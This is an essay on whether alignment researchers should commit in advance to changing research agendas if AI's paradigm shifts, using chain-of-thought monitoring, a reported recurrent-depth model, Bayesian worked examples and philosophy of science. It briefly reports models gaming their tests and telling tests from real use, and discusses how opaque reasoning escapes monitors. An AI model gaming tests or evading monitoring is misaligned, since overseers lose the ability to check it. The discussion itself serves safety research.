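# Committing in advance to change alignment research agendas when AI's paradigm shifts

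## What researchers would be committing to, and why the question arises

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to notice and contain a system that does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives its overseers persuasive answers it knows to be incorrect.

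Most alignment studies belong to a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that a person or group pursues for years, with an explanation of how success would make AI safer. People hire for an agenda, write software for it and earn a reputation in it. This makes it hard to give up, so researchers have reason to think in advance about when they would leave.

### The current paradigm

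Most alignment research today studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and assumes that the first dangerously powerful AI will resemble them. Developers build these models in much the same way, by pretraining a large neural network on text and other data, then fine-tuning it and applying reinforcement learning. Frontier AI built this way is the current paradigm.

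The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training a model. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on datasets chosen for a purpose. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct. Since the beginning of 2025, developers have improved models more through the later stages, and by letting them compute for longer on each question, than by making them larger.

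A paradigm change is a shift in how the most capable AI systems are built or work that is large enough that methods fitted to the current paradigm may fail. Candidates include a shift to systems that keep learning from their own experience after release, or to systems that learn to act in the world before they learn anything from human text.

### Why continuity matters

Alignment researchers develop their methods on existing systems and hope to use them on systems not yet built. Their results stay useful to the extent that the later systems resemble the earlier ones. (Shah and colleagues use "continuity" to mean that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Continuity in this sense could hold through a paradigm change.) How much less useful the results would become after such a change depends on the kind of work, and two kinds show the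 range.

Chain-of-thought monitoring needs models to reason in visible text. Many recent models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads those steps and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A late layer's results can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes them out and reads them in again, so a calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold must pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human writing. Monitors have caught models exploiting flaws in their tests, and these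 models often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

If a model could carry out long reasoning in its internal numbers, a chain-of-thought monitor would have little or nothing to read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) lists three conditions that future systems must meet for this kind of monitoring to remain possible: they must process and generate language, continue computing beyond a single pass through the network when in use, and leave traces of that computation that people can interpret as natural language, directly or after translation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, does not meet the first condition because it has no language.

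Evaluators can test for dangerous capabilities by observing only a system's behaviour. They write tasks that stand in for a harmful ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and see how well the system does. They could give most of the same tasks to a system that works quite differently inside, provided that it can take instructions and act on them. But the scores might no longer indicate what the system does elsewhere. They are already a weak guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Evaluators have also learned from years of work with language models which prompts bring out an ability and which scores deserve suspicion, and some of that experience would mislead them about an unfamiliar system. Because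 the tests would still produce scores, people might keep trusting them even if they had become less informative.

The same technical change can end one research agenda and leave another mostly intact, so whether it counts as a paradigm change depends partly on whose methods are being considered.

### Signs and triggers

A sign is an observable event that is more likely if a paradigm change is under way than if it is not. A trigger is a sign described precisely enough that outsiders could agree whether it has occurred. An episode in September 2026 shows how different the two can be.

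The Information reported on 1 September (*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*) that OpenAI had used a new technique in its forthcoming model Astra, and that Astra and similar models would therefore reveal less of their "thinking". The technique, recurrent depth, sends information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more before it has to write anything down. Hashim (2026) collected the reactions in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation, or how far it can reason in one step, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one step, so on Pachocki's account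 Astra must still write out much of its reasoning.

Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, noted that OpenAI itself said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Several of the experts in Kahn (2026), *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* "recurrent depth"?, were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following and extending its precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

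Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which lists new architectures as a threat to monitoring and suggests that developers might consider whether to proceed with a design that lacks a readable chain of thought. The two men had endorsed the same concern a year earlier, yet they disagreed about whether this was the event to worry about. In the accounts of Hashim and Kahn, neither side appeals to a threshold that both had accepted beforehand. The warning that new architectures may reduce monitorability describes a sign, but a trigger would have needed a quantity and a limit, such as a depth more than four times GPT-4's, or a stated fall in the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches.

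It would also have needed a fact that outsiders can check. The depth figure came from the company, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build most advanced models, so any trigger that refers to a model's internals is hard to use.

The word "paradigm" adds to the vagueness. Schulz treats the chatbots of 2022 to 2024 as one paradigm and the reasoning models that followed as another, so by his usage the paradigm changed in December 2024. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of Google DeepMind's plan, draws the boundary much more widely in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (Filan 2025, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*). He says that giving up transformers would not violate the plan's assumption that the current paradigm will continue, and that evolutionary search,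 which improves systems by variation and selection, would probably fit within it too. His example of something outside the paradigm is a digital copy of a human brain. Pressed for a likelier case, he suggests rule-based systems that do not rely on learning or search, and says that he finds good examples hard to think of. Albanie calls this one of the plan's looser assumptions. Its looseness makes it more likely to be true, but it also means that researchers would rarely have reason to say it had failed.

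### Four kinds of statement

Discussions of this subject often conflate four things a researcher might say. For example, a researcher's agenda might be chain-of-thought monitoring, and the most capable systems might stop reasoning in readable text.

A researcher who writes "We assume that the most capable systems will go on reasoning in readable text" is setting the scope of her plan without estimating how likely that outcome is. She may reasonably assume something she thinks less likely than not, if that is the case in which her work could help. Schulz writes that his whole agenda "hinges on this assumption".

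A researcher might predict, to take an invented figure, a 30% chance that the most capable system at the end of 2028 will not reason in readable text. Others can score this prediction when the date arrives, but it doesn't determine what the researcher will do. Of two people who both believe the 30%, one may leave the agenda now while the other stays until the end. Schulz has set up prediction markets on whether leading systems will still be reasoning models. In these markets, people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast.

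A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion on a larger question. A researcher states one by saying, "If the most capable systems stopped reasoning in readable text, I would no longer think monitoring worth years of my time." The term comes from a method for handling disagreements that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its workshops. Two people who disagree look for a more concrete question on which they also disagree, and whose answer would change either one's mind about the original dispute. To help people find one, CFAR offers the wording "It would take A, B, or C to make me stop believing X". A crux ties evidence to a conclusion but does not necessarily tie that conclusion to any action, so a researcher can stop believing in an agenda long before she stops working on it.

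An advance commitment is a statement, made before the evidence arrives, of what one will believe or do if a given event occurs. The researcher in the example might write: "If, before the end of 2028, the two leading developers both state in their published documentation that outside monitors can no longer follow their best model's reasoning, I will start no new monitoring projects, and within six months I will move my group to behavioural testing." Because this specifies an event, an action and a deadline, a colleague could tell whether she had kept her word. A commitment may concern belief alone, such as a promise to cut one's confidence in the agenda from 70% to 20%. The right size of the cut depends on how many times more likely the event is under one hypothesis than under the other, a ratio called the Bayes factor. A researcher can also commit to expanding the agenda if models' reasoning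 is still readable at a given date.

Schulz comes close to such a commitment. He writes that if a fundamentally different paradigm replaced reasoning models before AI became dangerous, his methods would become irrelevant and safety efforts "would need to pivot accordingly". His three conditions supply much of what a trigger requires, but he does not say what observation would show that the conditions had failed, who would pivot, or to what. Since he allows for translating unreadable reasoning back into text, a defender of his methods could always reply that a better translator was coming.

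### Why say it beforehand

After the event, people can reinterpret both the evidence and what they had believed. They can read Astra's recurrent depth as a modest refinement of the transformer or as the start of something else. Someone who has spent five years on monitoring has reasons to prefer the mild reading, while someone who has spent five years predicting that monitoring would fail has reasons to prefer the severe one. Someone who assumed that readable reasoning would last can later say, sincerely, that he only ever meant it as a working hypothesis. Without a dated text, neither he nor anyone else can correct this. CFAR advises people to define their terms, attach numbers where they can, and put specific predictions on paper, where the wording stays fixed unless someone openly changes it.

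A good argument against committing in advance is that a researcher who chooses a trigger years ahead knows little about what will happen, and may pick an event that turns out not to matter. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their present form could get in the way of better safety methods. The usual alternative is to replan as needed. Albanie, for example, thinks it highly likely that his team will replan within the five years or so that its plan covers. Replanning keeps every option open, but if a group has not said what would make it replan, no one can tell whether it has done so too late. Allowing revisions partly answers the objection to committing in advance, as long as the researcher publishes each one before the trigger occurs and keeps the old version available.

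Few alignment researchers have published a full advance commitment, with a trigger, a response and a date, so much of the evidence on whether such commitments would work is indirect. It comes from partial statements like Schulz's, from agendas that people dropped without having named a trigger in advance, and from the behaviour of scientists in other fields.

Four practices achieve part of what an advance commitment would. A researcher can publish a list of cruxes, so that colleagues know what evidence to bring her, but this does not bind her to act on it. She can put forecasting questions to a market or a panel and get an early warning with a probability attached. She can write an abandonment condition, a trigger for stopping an agenda, which is the closest of the four to a full commitment but may leave out what she will do next. The last practice, spreading effort across paradigms, is mainly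 for funders and large organisations. They divide money and people among agendas that rest on different assumptions, so that when one assumption fails, somebody is already working on the alternative. This does not depend on anyone recognising the right moment to leave an agenda or being willing to leave it, but some of the money always goes to preparing for a kind of AI that never arrives.

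## How a commitment to update works in theory

A researcher who promises to change her mind if a sign appears also has to say by how much. She can use probability theory to calculate this from her estimates of how likely the sign is if a paradigm change is coming and how likely it is if not. Whether she should then change her agenda also depends on how valuable each agenda is and what she would lose by switching. The numbers in the worked example below are invented.

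### From a sign to a belief

Call H the hypothesis that the first powerful AI will not be LLM-like, meaning that it will differ so much from large language models that methods fitted to them may fail. Call E the sign. P(H) stands for the probability of H, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. There are two ways to work out the chance that H is true and E also occurs, and they must agree:

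P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The same equation holds for not-H, the hypothesis that powerful AI will be LLM-like. Dividing the equation for H by the one for not-H removes P(E) and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds after the sign equal the odds before it, multiplied by the Bayes factor.

Suppose the researcher puts H at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. She thinks the sign has a 60% chance of appearing if H is true and a 15% chance if it is false, so the Bayes factor is 4. If she sees the sign, her odds become 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. If she does not see it, the factor is 40% divided by 85%, a little under one half, and her 30% falls to 17%. Counting 1,000 imaginary cases gives the same result:

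| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is not LLM-like | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Powerful AI is LLM-like | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 285 | 715 | 1,000 |

Of the 285 cases with the sign, 180 (63%) are paradigm changes, as are 120 (17%) of the 715 cases without it. Weighting each belief by how often she would end up holding it gives 0.285 × 63% + 0.715 × 17%, which is 30% again. Her expected future belief equals her present belief whatever the numbers. Multiplying the chance of the sign by her belief after seeing it gives the chance that H is true and the sign appears. Doing the same for no sign gives the chance that H is true and the sign does not appear. These two chances cover every case in which H is true, so they add up to P(H).

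A researcher can easily break this rule by promising to raise her estimate if the sign appears but intending to stay at 30% if it doesn't. If the sign's appearance would raise her estimate, its absence must lower it. Similarly, if she expects to be more worried next year than she is now, she already has reason to be more worried. How much the sign's absence should lower her estimate depends on how long she has waited. If the sign was equally likely to appear at any point in a four-year period and two years have passed without it, her estimate should have fallen only to 24%.

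Of the three inputs, the 15% is probably the most important to write down beforehand. After the sign has appeared, someone attached to the current agenda can persuade himself that it would quite likely have appeared anyway. If he raises that chance from 15% to 50% and then applies Bayes' rule correctly, the Bayes factor drops from 4 to 1.2 and his estimate rises only to 34%.

### From a belief to a decision

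Suppose the current agenda is worth 10 units if powerful AI stays LLM-like and 2 if it does not. An alternative agenda is worth 3 if AI stays LLM-like and 8 if it does not. Write p for the researcher's probability that AI will not be LLM-like, and c for her switching cost, which is what she loses in skills, reputation, staff and funding by moving, in the same units. The expected values are:

Staying: 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

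Switching: 3(1 − p) + 8p − c = 3 + 5p − c

Switching is better when 13p is greater than 7 + c, so she should move when

p > (7 + c) / 13

If switching carries no penalty, the threshold is 54%. The sign brings her estimate to 63%, so she should switch. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 69% and she should stay, even though she now thinks her agenda probably rests on a false assumption. With a penalty of 6 or more, no evidence could justify switching, because even if she were certain the world had changed, the alternative would be worth only 6 more than her current agenda.

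At a cost of 2, she should still leave if a second, independent sign of the same strength appears. The signs are independent if, whether or not H is true, seeing the first does not change the chance of seeing the second. Their Bayes factors then multiply, which raises the odds to 48 to 7 and her estimate to 87%.

Someone could also compensate her for part of the cost of moving, which is 2. At 63%, the alternative is worth 1.2 more than her current agenda before that cost, so she will switch if someone else covers more than 0.8 of it. Whether anyone should pay depends on what the cost consists of. If moving would damage her career without making her less useful, a payment of just over 0.8 buys research worth 1.2 more. If the cost is safety work that nobody does while she retrains, the payment makes her willing to move but does not replace the lost work, and the switch produces an expected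 net loss of 0.8.

The threshold also differs between people in the same group. A new doctoral student who has not yet specialised has a switching cost near zero, so she should choose the alternative at 63%, while her supervisor, with a switching cost of 2, should continue with the current agenda. Both choices are consistent with the same belief.

A researcher can choose a sign by working backwards from the threshold. If she starts from 30%, she needs a Bayes factor of about 2.7 to justify a move with no switching cost, and 5.25 with a switching cost of 2. If she can't think of any single event that strong, she should not promise to leave when one event occurs.

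### False alarms, missed signs and correlated signs

The sign appears in 285 cases, of which 105 (37%) are false alarms, and it is absent in 120 of the 300 paradigm changes (40%). A researcher with no switching cost gets 7.6 units on average if she always stays, 7.9 if she switches when she sees the sign, and 9.4 if she knows in advance which kind of AI is coming. Following the sign therefore gives her about a fifth of the gain she would get from perfect foresight.

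With a switching cost of 2, leaving whenever the sign appears is on average 0.23 worse than never leaving. Leaving only when both of two independent signs have appeared is 0.29 better than never leaving, provided that nothing is lost by waiting for the second one. (The value of information, in decision theorists' sense of the expected gain from learning an answer before choosing, is about 0.35 for the single sign if moving is free. It is zero if moving costs 2, because she would stay whether or not the sign appeared.)

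A researcher who chooses a stricter sign will have fewer false alarms but miss more paradigm changes. Suppose a strict sign has a 30% chance of appearing if a change is coming and a 3% chance if not. Its Bayes factor is 10, so seeing it raises her estimate that a change is coming from 30% to 81%. That is high enough to justify leaving her agenda even with a switching penalty of 2, but the sign misses seven changes in ten. A looser sign, with chances of 90% and 45%, misses only one in ten, but its Bayes factor is 2. Seeing it raises her estimate to 46%, which is too low to justify leaving even with no penalty.

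Signs that share a cause are weaker evidence than they appear. One developer might adopt a new architecture, and a second might copy it a few months later because the first published good scores. Suppose the second follows the first 90% of the time if a paradigm change is under way and 75% of the time if the architecture is only a passing fashion. The second adoption then has a Bayes factor of 1.2, which raises the researcher's probability of a paradigm change from 63% to 67%. A researcher who treated it as independent would reach 87% and leave the agenda. The right estimate to write down in advance is how likely the second sign is once the first has appeared.

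### Precise triggers and faithful triggers

A trigger is faithful to the extent that it occurs when, and only when, the thing it stands for occurs. Making a trigger precise often makes it less faithful. Someone who works on chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, needs to know whether a monitor can still follow how a model reaches its decisions. The trigger "a model whose depth is more than four times GPT-4's" is much easier to check, at least if the developer publishes the model's depth. But a very deep model might still write out most of its reasoning, and a shallower one might learn to write text that misleads its monitor. A developer who wanted to avoid criticism could also keep a model's depth just below the threshold.

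If, in the example, a precise trigger occurs 80% of the time when the sign is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, the chance that the trigger occurs is 52% if a paradigm change is coming and 20.5% if not. The Bayes factor falls from 4 to about 2.5, and the trigger raises the researcher's probability that a change is coming from 30% to only 52%. That is just below the 54% she would need if switching were free, so the trigger does not justify switching, although the sign itself did.

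The alternative is to keep the faithful wording and let the researcher judge whether the sign has appeared. If she is reluctant to see it, she might admit it only half the time when it is present, and never imagine it when it is absent. When she does admit it, the Bayes factor is still 4, so she is right to move, but she misses 70% of paradigm changes. If switching carries no penalty, she does 0.17 better on average than someone who never moves, while someone who mechanically obeyed the precise trigger would do 0.07 worse. If she never admitted the sign, her gain would be zero. A precise trigger is the better choice when self-deception is likely and the measurable quantity closely tracks what matters, and both conditions vary from one agenda to another.

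### Binding oneself, announcing and delegating

A researcher gains nothing by committing in advance if she will later weigh the evidence fairly and give the drawbacks of changing agendas the same weight she gives them now. She would make the same decision without the commitment, and she would know more when she made it. Commitment helps only if she expects her later self to misread the evidence or to give too much weight to drawbacks such as embarrassment.

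She could bind herself by arranging to lose something if she stays after the trigger occurs. For example, her grant could end automatically, or she could forfeit a deposit held by a third party. If she would lose k units by staying, her threshold becomes (7 + c − k) / 13. A penalty for staying has exactly the same effect on her choice as a payment of the same size for leaving. With a switching cost of 2, a penalty of 0.8 is enough to make her switch at about 63%.

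A binding commitment prevents her from using later evidence. After the first sign appears, there is a 57% chance that the second, independent sign will not appear by its deadline. Her estimate would then fall to 45%, and staying would have been better even if moving were free. A rule that forced her to move at the first sign would have made her give up 1.2 units of expected value, plus the cost of moving.

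Breaking a publicly announced promise also carries a penalty, but she does not control its size. It depends on whether colleagues remember the promise, can tell that the trigger has occurred, and think less of her for breaking it. If she has a good reason to stay, she can publish it and perhaps lose little, but she can do the same with a bad reason that sounds good. Announcing the promise also lets colleagues who think the 15% should be 40% say so before any sign appears, when nobody knows whom the correction will favour.

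Handing the decision to a funder or a panel takes it away from the researcher, who has the most to lose. But outsiders usually know less about the technical question, so they may misjudge the sign as often as a crude trigger does, and a funder who has paid for a rival agenda has his own interests. Outsiders may also ignore what the researcher would lose by switching, in which case they would move her at 54% when she would wait for 69%. Moving her earlier is an improvement if she would mainly lose pride, but a mistake if she would mainly lose expertise. It may be sensible for outsiders to decide whether the trigger has occurred and for the researcher to decide how to respond and publish her reasons.

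### The dispute over refutation conditions

Philosophers of science have argued for a century about whether people should have to say in advance what would make them give up a theory. Karl Popper thought they should. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case using his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to see it as a weakness that the theory could explain any human behaviour. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars seen close to the sun during an eclipse would look slightly out of place, and photographs could have shown that they did not.

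Popper concluded that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a test that the theory might have failed, and that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He wrote that people can escape refutation by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail, or by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory after it has failed. Albanie's broad reading of the current paradigm leaves room for vague predictions, and Schulz's allowance for translated reasoning leaves room for revising the theory after it fails.

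In Bayesian terms, a Popperian refutation is the extreme case in which the observed event has zero probability under the theory, so one observation is enough to reject it. Signs of a paradigm change are seldom that decisive. Popper would not have accepted this Bayesian reading because, according to the philosopher Imre Lakatos (Lakatos 1973, *Science and Pseudoscience*), he argued that the probability of any theory is zero however much evidence there is.

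The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already described a difficulty with refutation in a 1906 book. *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from that book, discusses Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles. The theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air, but the physicist Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The prediction also depended on many other assumptions, such as how water attracts and repels the particles, so the experiment showed that at least one assumption was false but not which one. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle theory consistent with Foucault's result if they had considered it worth the trouble.

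Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went further than Duhem. He argued that our statements about the world are tested against experience together, and that we can hold any one of them true if we change enough of the others, even by dismissing contrary experience as hallucination. Duhem thought that "good sense" eventually settles what logic leaves open. For example, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years with one correction after another, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not oblige him to. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, likewise argues against reading Duhem as saying that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem added that nothing delays such decisions more than the vanity that makes a physicist too indulgent towards his own system. This is a reason to announce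 the trigger for changing agendas, or to let someone else judge whether it has been met.

Bayes' rule gives a way to divide the blame for a failed prediction between an agenda's central claim and the way the group tested it. Suppose a group is 70% confident in the central claim that a good monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. It is also 60% confident that it has trained its own monitor well, and it treats the two beliefs as independent. It predicts that the monitor will catch nine out of ten planted cases. For simplicity, assume the test succeeds if both beliefs are true and fails otherwise. If the test fails, the group's confidence in the central claim should fall from 70% to 48%, and its confidence in its own monitor from 60% to 31%. The group is therefore right to suspect its monitor first. If it had been 95% sure of the monitor before the test, its confidence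 in the central claim should have fallen to 10%.

So blaming an auxiliary assumption is legitimate, but it has consequences that others can check. The group can try its monitor on a model whose reasoning is known to be readable. If the monitor works there, the group can no longer blame the monitor, and in this simplified case the central claim must be false. Popper's demand can therefore be modified to meet Duhem's objection. A researcher should state beforehand her auxiliary assumptions, how confident she is in each, and how she will test them if the main prediction fails.

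### Lakatos's case for persisting

Lakatos thought that Popper had misunderstood how good scientists behave. He says they "have thick skins" and treat a result that contradicts their theory as an anomaly to explain or set aside. If Popper had asked Newtonian physicists what experiment would make them give up Newton's theory, some would have had no answer. They didn't necessarily need one, since the theory went on to great successes even though it could not properly explain the moon's motion when Newton published it.

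Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian looks for another planet pulling on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions turn out false. Lakatos's favourite example of success was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both Newton and Halley had died. His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers, he said, explained every failed prediction after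 the event.

On Lakatos's view, no experiment ever obliges a scientist to abandon a research programme. New programmes may need decades to get going. It is "not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to improve it, as long as its failures are on the public record. Lakatos also held that there is "no refutation without a better theory".

One case supports Lakatos's caution. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with him, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in tested intelligence by environment was degenerating, compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed large gains in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the environmental programme in the lead. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have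 stopped supporting that programme.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, questioned the purpose of Lakatos's verdicts on research programmes. If scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them, the rules will end some programmes that would have recovered. If the rules only describe a programme's health, they hardly differ from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that he offered appraisal, not advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open. The switching example suggests a partial answer. Appraisal of a programme can help set p, and advice comes from combining p with payoffs and costs. People who agree on the appraisal can then act differently for reasons they can state, so they have much more guidance than "anything goes" even without a single rule for everyone.

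Two features of alignment research weaken the argument for persisting. First, Lakatos could accept waiting decades because a slow programme in physics mostly harms the careers of the people in it. Alignment researchers hope to have working methods before dangerous AI arrives, and a programme that recovered after that would be too late to help. Second, a paradigm change need not refute any findings. Findings about monitoring readable reasoning would remain true of models that reason readably. But the forecast that dangerous AI will be such a model would have failed, and no change to the programme's protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses could repair it. Lakatos's argument is therefore a much better defence for a monitoring group whose monitor does badly on today's models than for one whose models have disappeared from the frontier.

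### Promising to review, to shift or to stop

A promise to review the agenda when a trigger occurs stands up best to these objections. The trigger does not have to show which assumption failed, which Duhem said no experiment could do, and it does not require researchers to abandon an agenda that might recover. It can also be precise without being very faithful. The precise trigger described earlier was too crude to justify a move. If it only starts a review that establishes whether the sign is really present, a researcher with no switching cost gains 0.28 on average, compared with 0.35 if she followed the sign with perfect accuracy. Reviews would occur in about 30% of cases and be worth holding as long as each cost less than 0.9.

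Reviewers can always recommend carrying on, so the promise needs a named reviewer, a deadline, and a list of the findings that would require action. At each review, the group could also commit to publishing which predictions it made before the results and which explanations it added afterward, roughly the public record that Lakatos asked for. If the researcher's switching cost is 2, confirming one sign is not enough, and the reviewers should look for independent evidence.

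In the example, moving half a group produces half the gain or loss of moving all of it, so if a full switch is a mistake, a half switch is too. The case for a partial shift therefore rests on differences between people, or on diminishing returns to adding researchers to one agenda, which are covered in models of dividing effort. At 63%, moving a fifth of the group is worth 0.24 before subtracting the losses from switching, which may be smaller than 0.24 if that fifth consists of new students and people between projects. A group whose estimate might fall between 54% and 69% could therefore reasonably promise, "We will start no new projects, and new staff will work on the alternative." This also leaves enough people in place to resume the old agenda after a false alarm. But a group could keep making small shifts indefinitely to avoid a decision, so each shift should come with the trigger for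 the next.

An abandonment condition requires the strongest evidence. A researcher with a switching cost of 2 needs a sign with a Bayes factor above 5.25, or two nearly independent signs whose combined factor is that high, and she needs to have checked her auxiliary assumptions. She usually also needs another agenda to switch to, much as Lakatos said that refuting a theory takes a better one. In the example, the current agenda is still worth 2 even if AI is certainly not LLM-like, so stopping without an alternative would only lose that value.

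A failed agenda can sometimes do harm, as tests for dangerous capabilities would if people kept trusting their scores. Suppose an agenda is worth 10 if the paradigm holds and −2 if it shifts. If p is the probability of a shift, the agenda's expected value is 10 − 12p, which falls below zero once p passes 83%. Two independent signs of a shift would raise the researcher's estimate of p to 87%, and she should then stop even if she had no alternative.

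## Assumptions, cruxes and conditions that alignment researchers have written down

Anyone who promises to review an agenda needs to write down five things: the assumption the agenda rests on, a sign that the assumption is failing, a way to measure that sign, a response, and the name of the person responsible for carrying it out. Stating an assumption carries almost no risk for its author. The later items are riskier because each makes it easier for others to show that the author did not act. Most published alignment documents include only the first two.

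### Google DeepMind's plan

The summary of Google DeepMind's plan lists four assumptions, and Shah and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from each:

- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level. People will then be unable to judge everything a system does, so they will need AI systems to help them oversee it.
- Powerful AI may arrive by 2030. The team therefore prefers methods that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models.
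- AI may speed up AI research, which would speed up AI further. People might have little time to react, so AI systems may have to do part of the safety work.
- Capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grow. The team can therefore test its methods as it goes, and prepare only for the next few steps in scale.

This list has no separate entry for the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, which is the first of five assumptions in the main text. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm as increasing computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. Elsewhere they say that they focus on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that gain their abilities through gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's connections. Evolutionary search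 need not use gradients, but Albanie told Filan that it would probably fit within the paradigm. If so, a powerful system built by evolutionary search without gradients would be consistent with the assumption but outside the plan's focus.

Shah and colleagues name two developments that would prove the assumption false. First, progress could slow drastically before AI becomes dangerous. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but they expect the plan to fail gracefully because the danger would shrink too. Second, a new paradigm could replace the current one. Many of their plans would then "no longer be appropriate", and they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

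Nearly all the useful numbers in their argument concern the slowdown, which is the less harmful of the two. They cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's is feasible by 2030. Anyone could turn these into triggers, such as growth in training computation falling below twofold a year. They argue that a new paradigm is unlikely because the current one has a head start in money and skilled people, investors have little reason to fund rivals while it keeps producing results, and no rival shows similar promise. They offer no measure of how close a rival has come, so they name no level at which they would begin to reconsider.

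They concede that rising training costs could make cheaper alternatives attractive. Cost seems to have been part of the appeal of recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports that studies have found such designs can match standard transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power, and that business customers had been complaining about their bills.

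Filan suggested roughly estimating the risk of a paradigm change with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of an event based on how long people have watched without seeing it. If the current paradigm has lasted 12 years, Filan said, its chance of failing in any one year is roughly one in 12. Applying the full rule to the five years that the plan covers gives a 28% chance of a change. Counting from only seven years ago gives 38%, and counting from 40 years ago, which may suit Albanie's broad definition better, gives 11%. These estimates use no other evidence about AI, but even an 11% chance is high enough to justify working out the response now.

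Shah and colleagues assume continuity, so they expect to detect flawed assumptions by testing their methods on each generation of models. They could tolerate surprises if no single step takes a model from incapable to reliable at a task, if surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and if each stays within a narrow skill. An evaluator could check these conditions against test scores, but would first need to define "rare" and "narrow" numerically.

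Testing of this kind would catch a method that was slowly failing on Google DeepMind's own models, but it would not reveal that a competitor had begun building a different kind of system. A new kind of system might also improve smoothly for years from a low base and overtake the old kind without any jump for the team to notice.

Filan asked how the approach could work if AI research became so fast that new safety measures were due every few days. Albanie answered that the team would reassess its safety margins at ever shorter intervals, that AI systems would have to do much of this work, and that development would have to stop if the team could not become confident enough to continue. He did not say how much confidence would be enough or who would order the stop.

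The most usable sign in the plan concerns a risk that Shah and colleagues defer. A model that learned a great deal while in use might change its goals, which could undo the safety its training gave it. They think that learning this powerful may require "significant architectural innovation", because current architectures give up much of their capacity for long sequential reasoning in exchange for fast parallel training. They recommend continuing to measure how well AI systems learn new things on the spot. Recurrent depth is an architectural change that adds sequential steps, but the plan contains no figure for judging whether Astra's version adds enough of them to matter.

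### One assumption rewritten as a trigger

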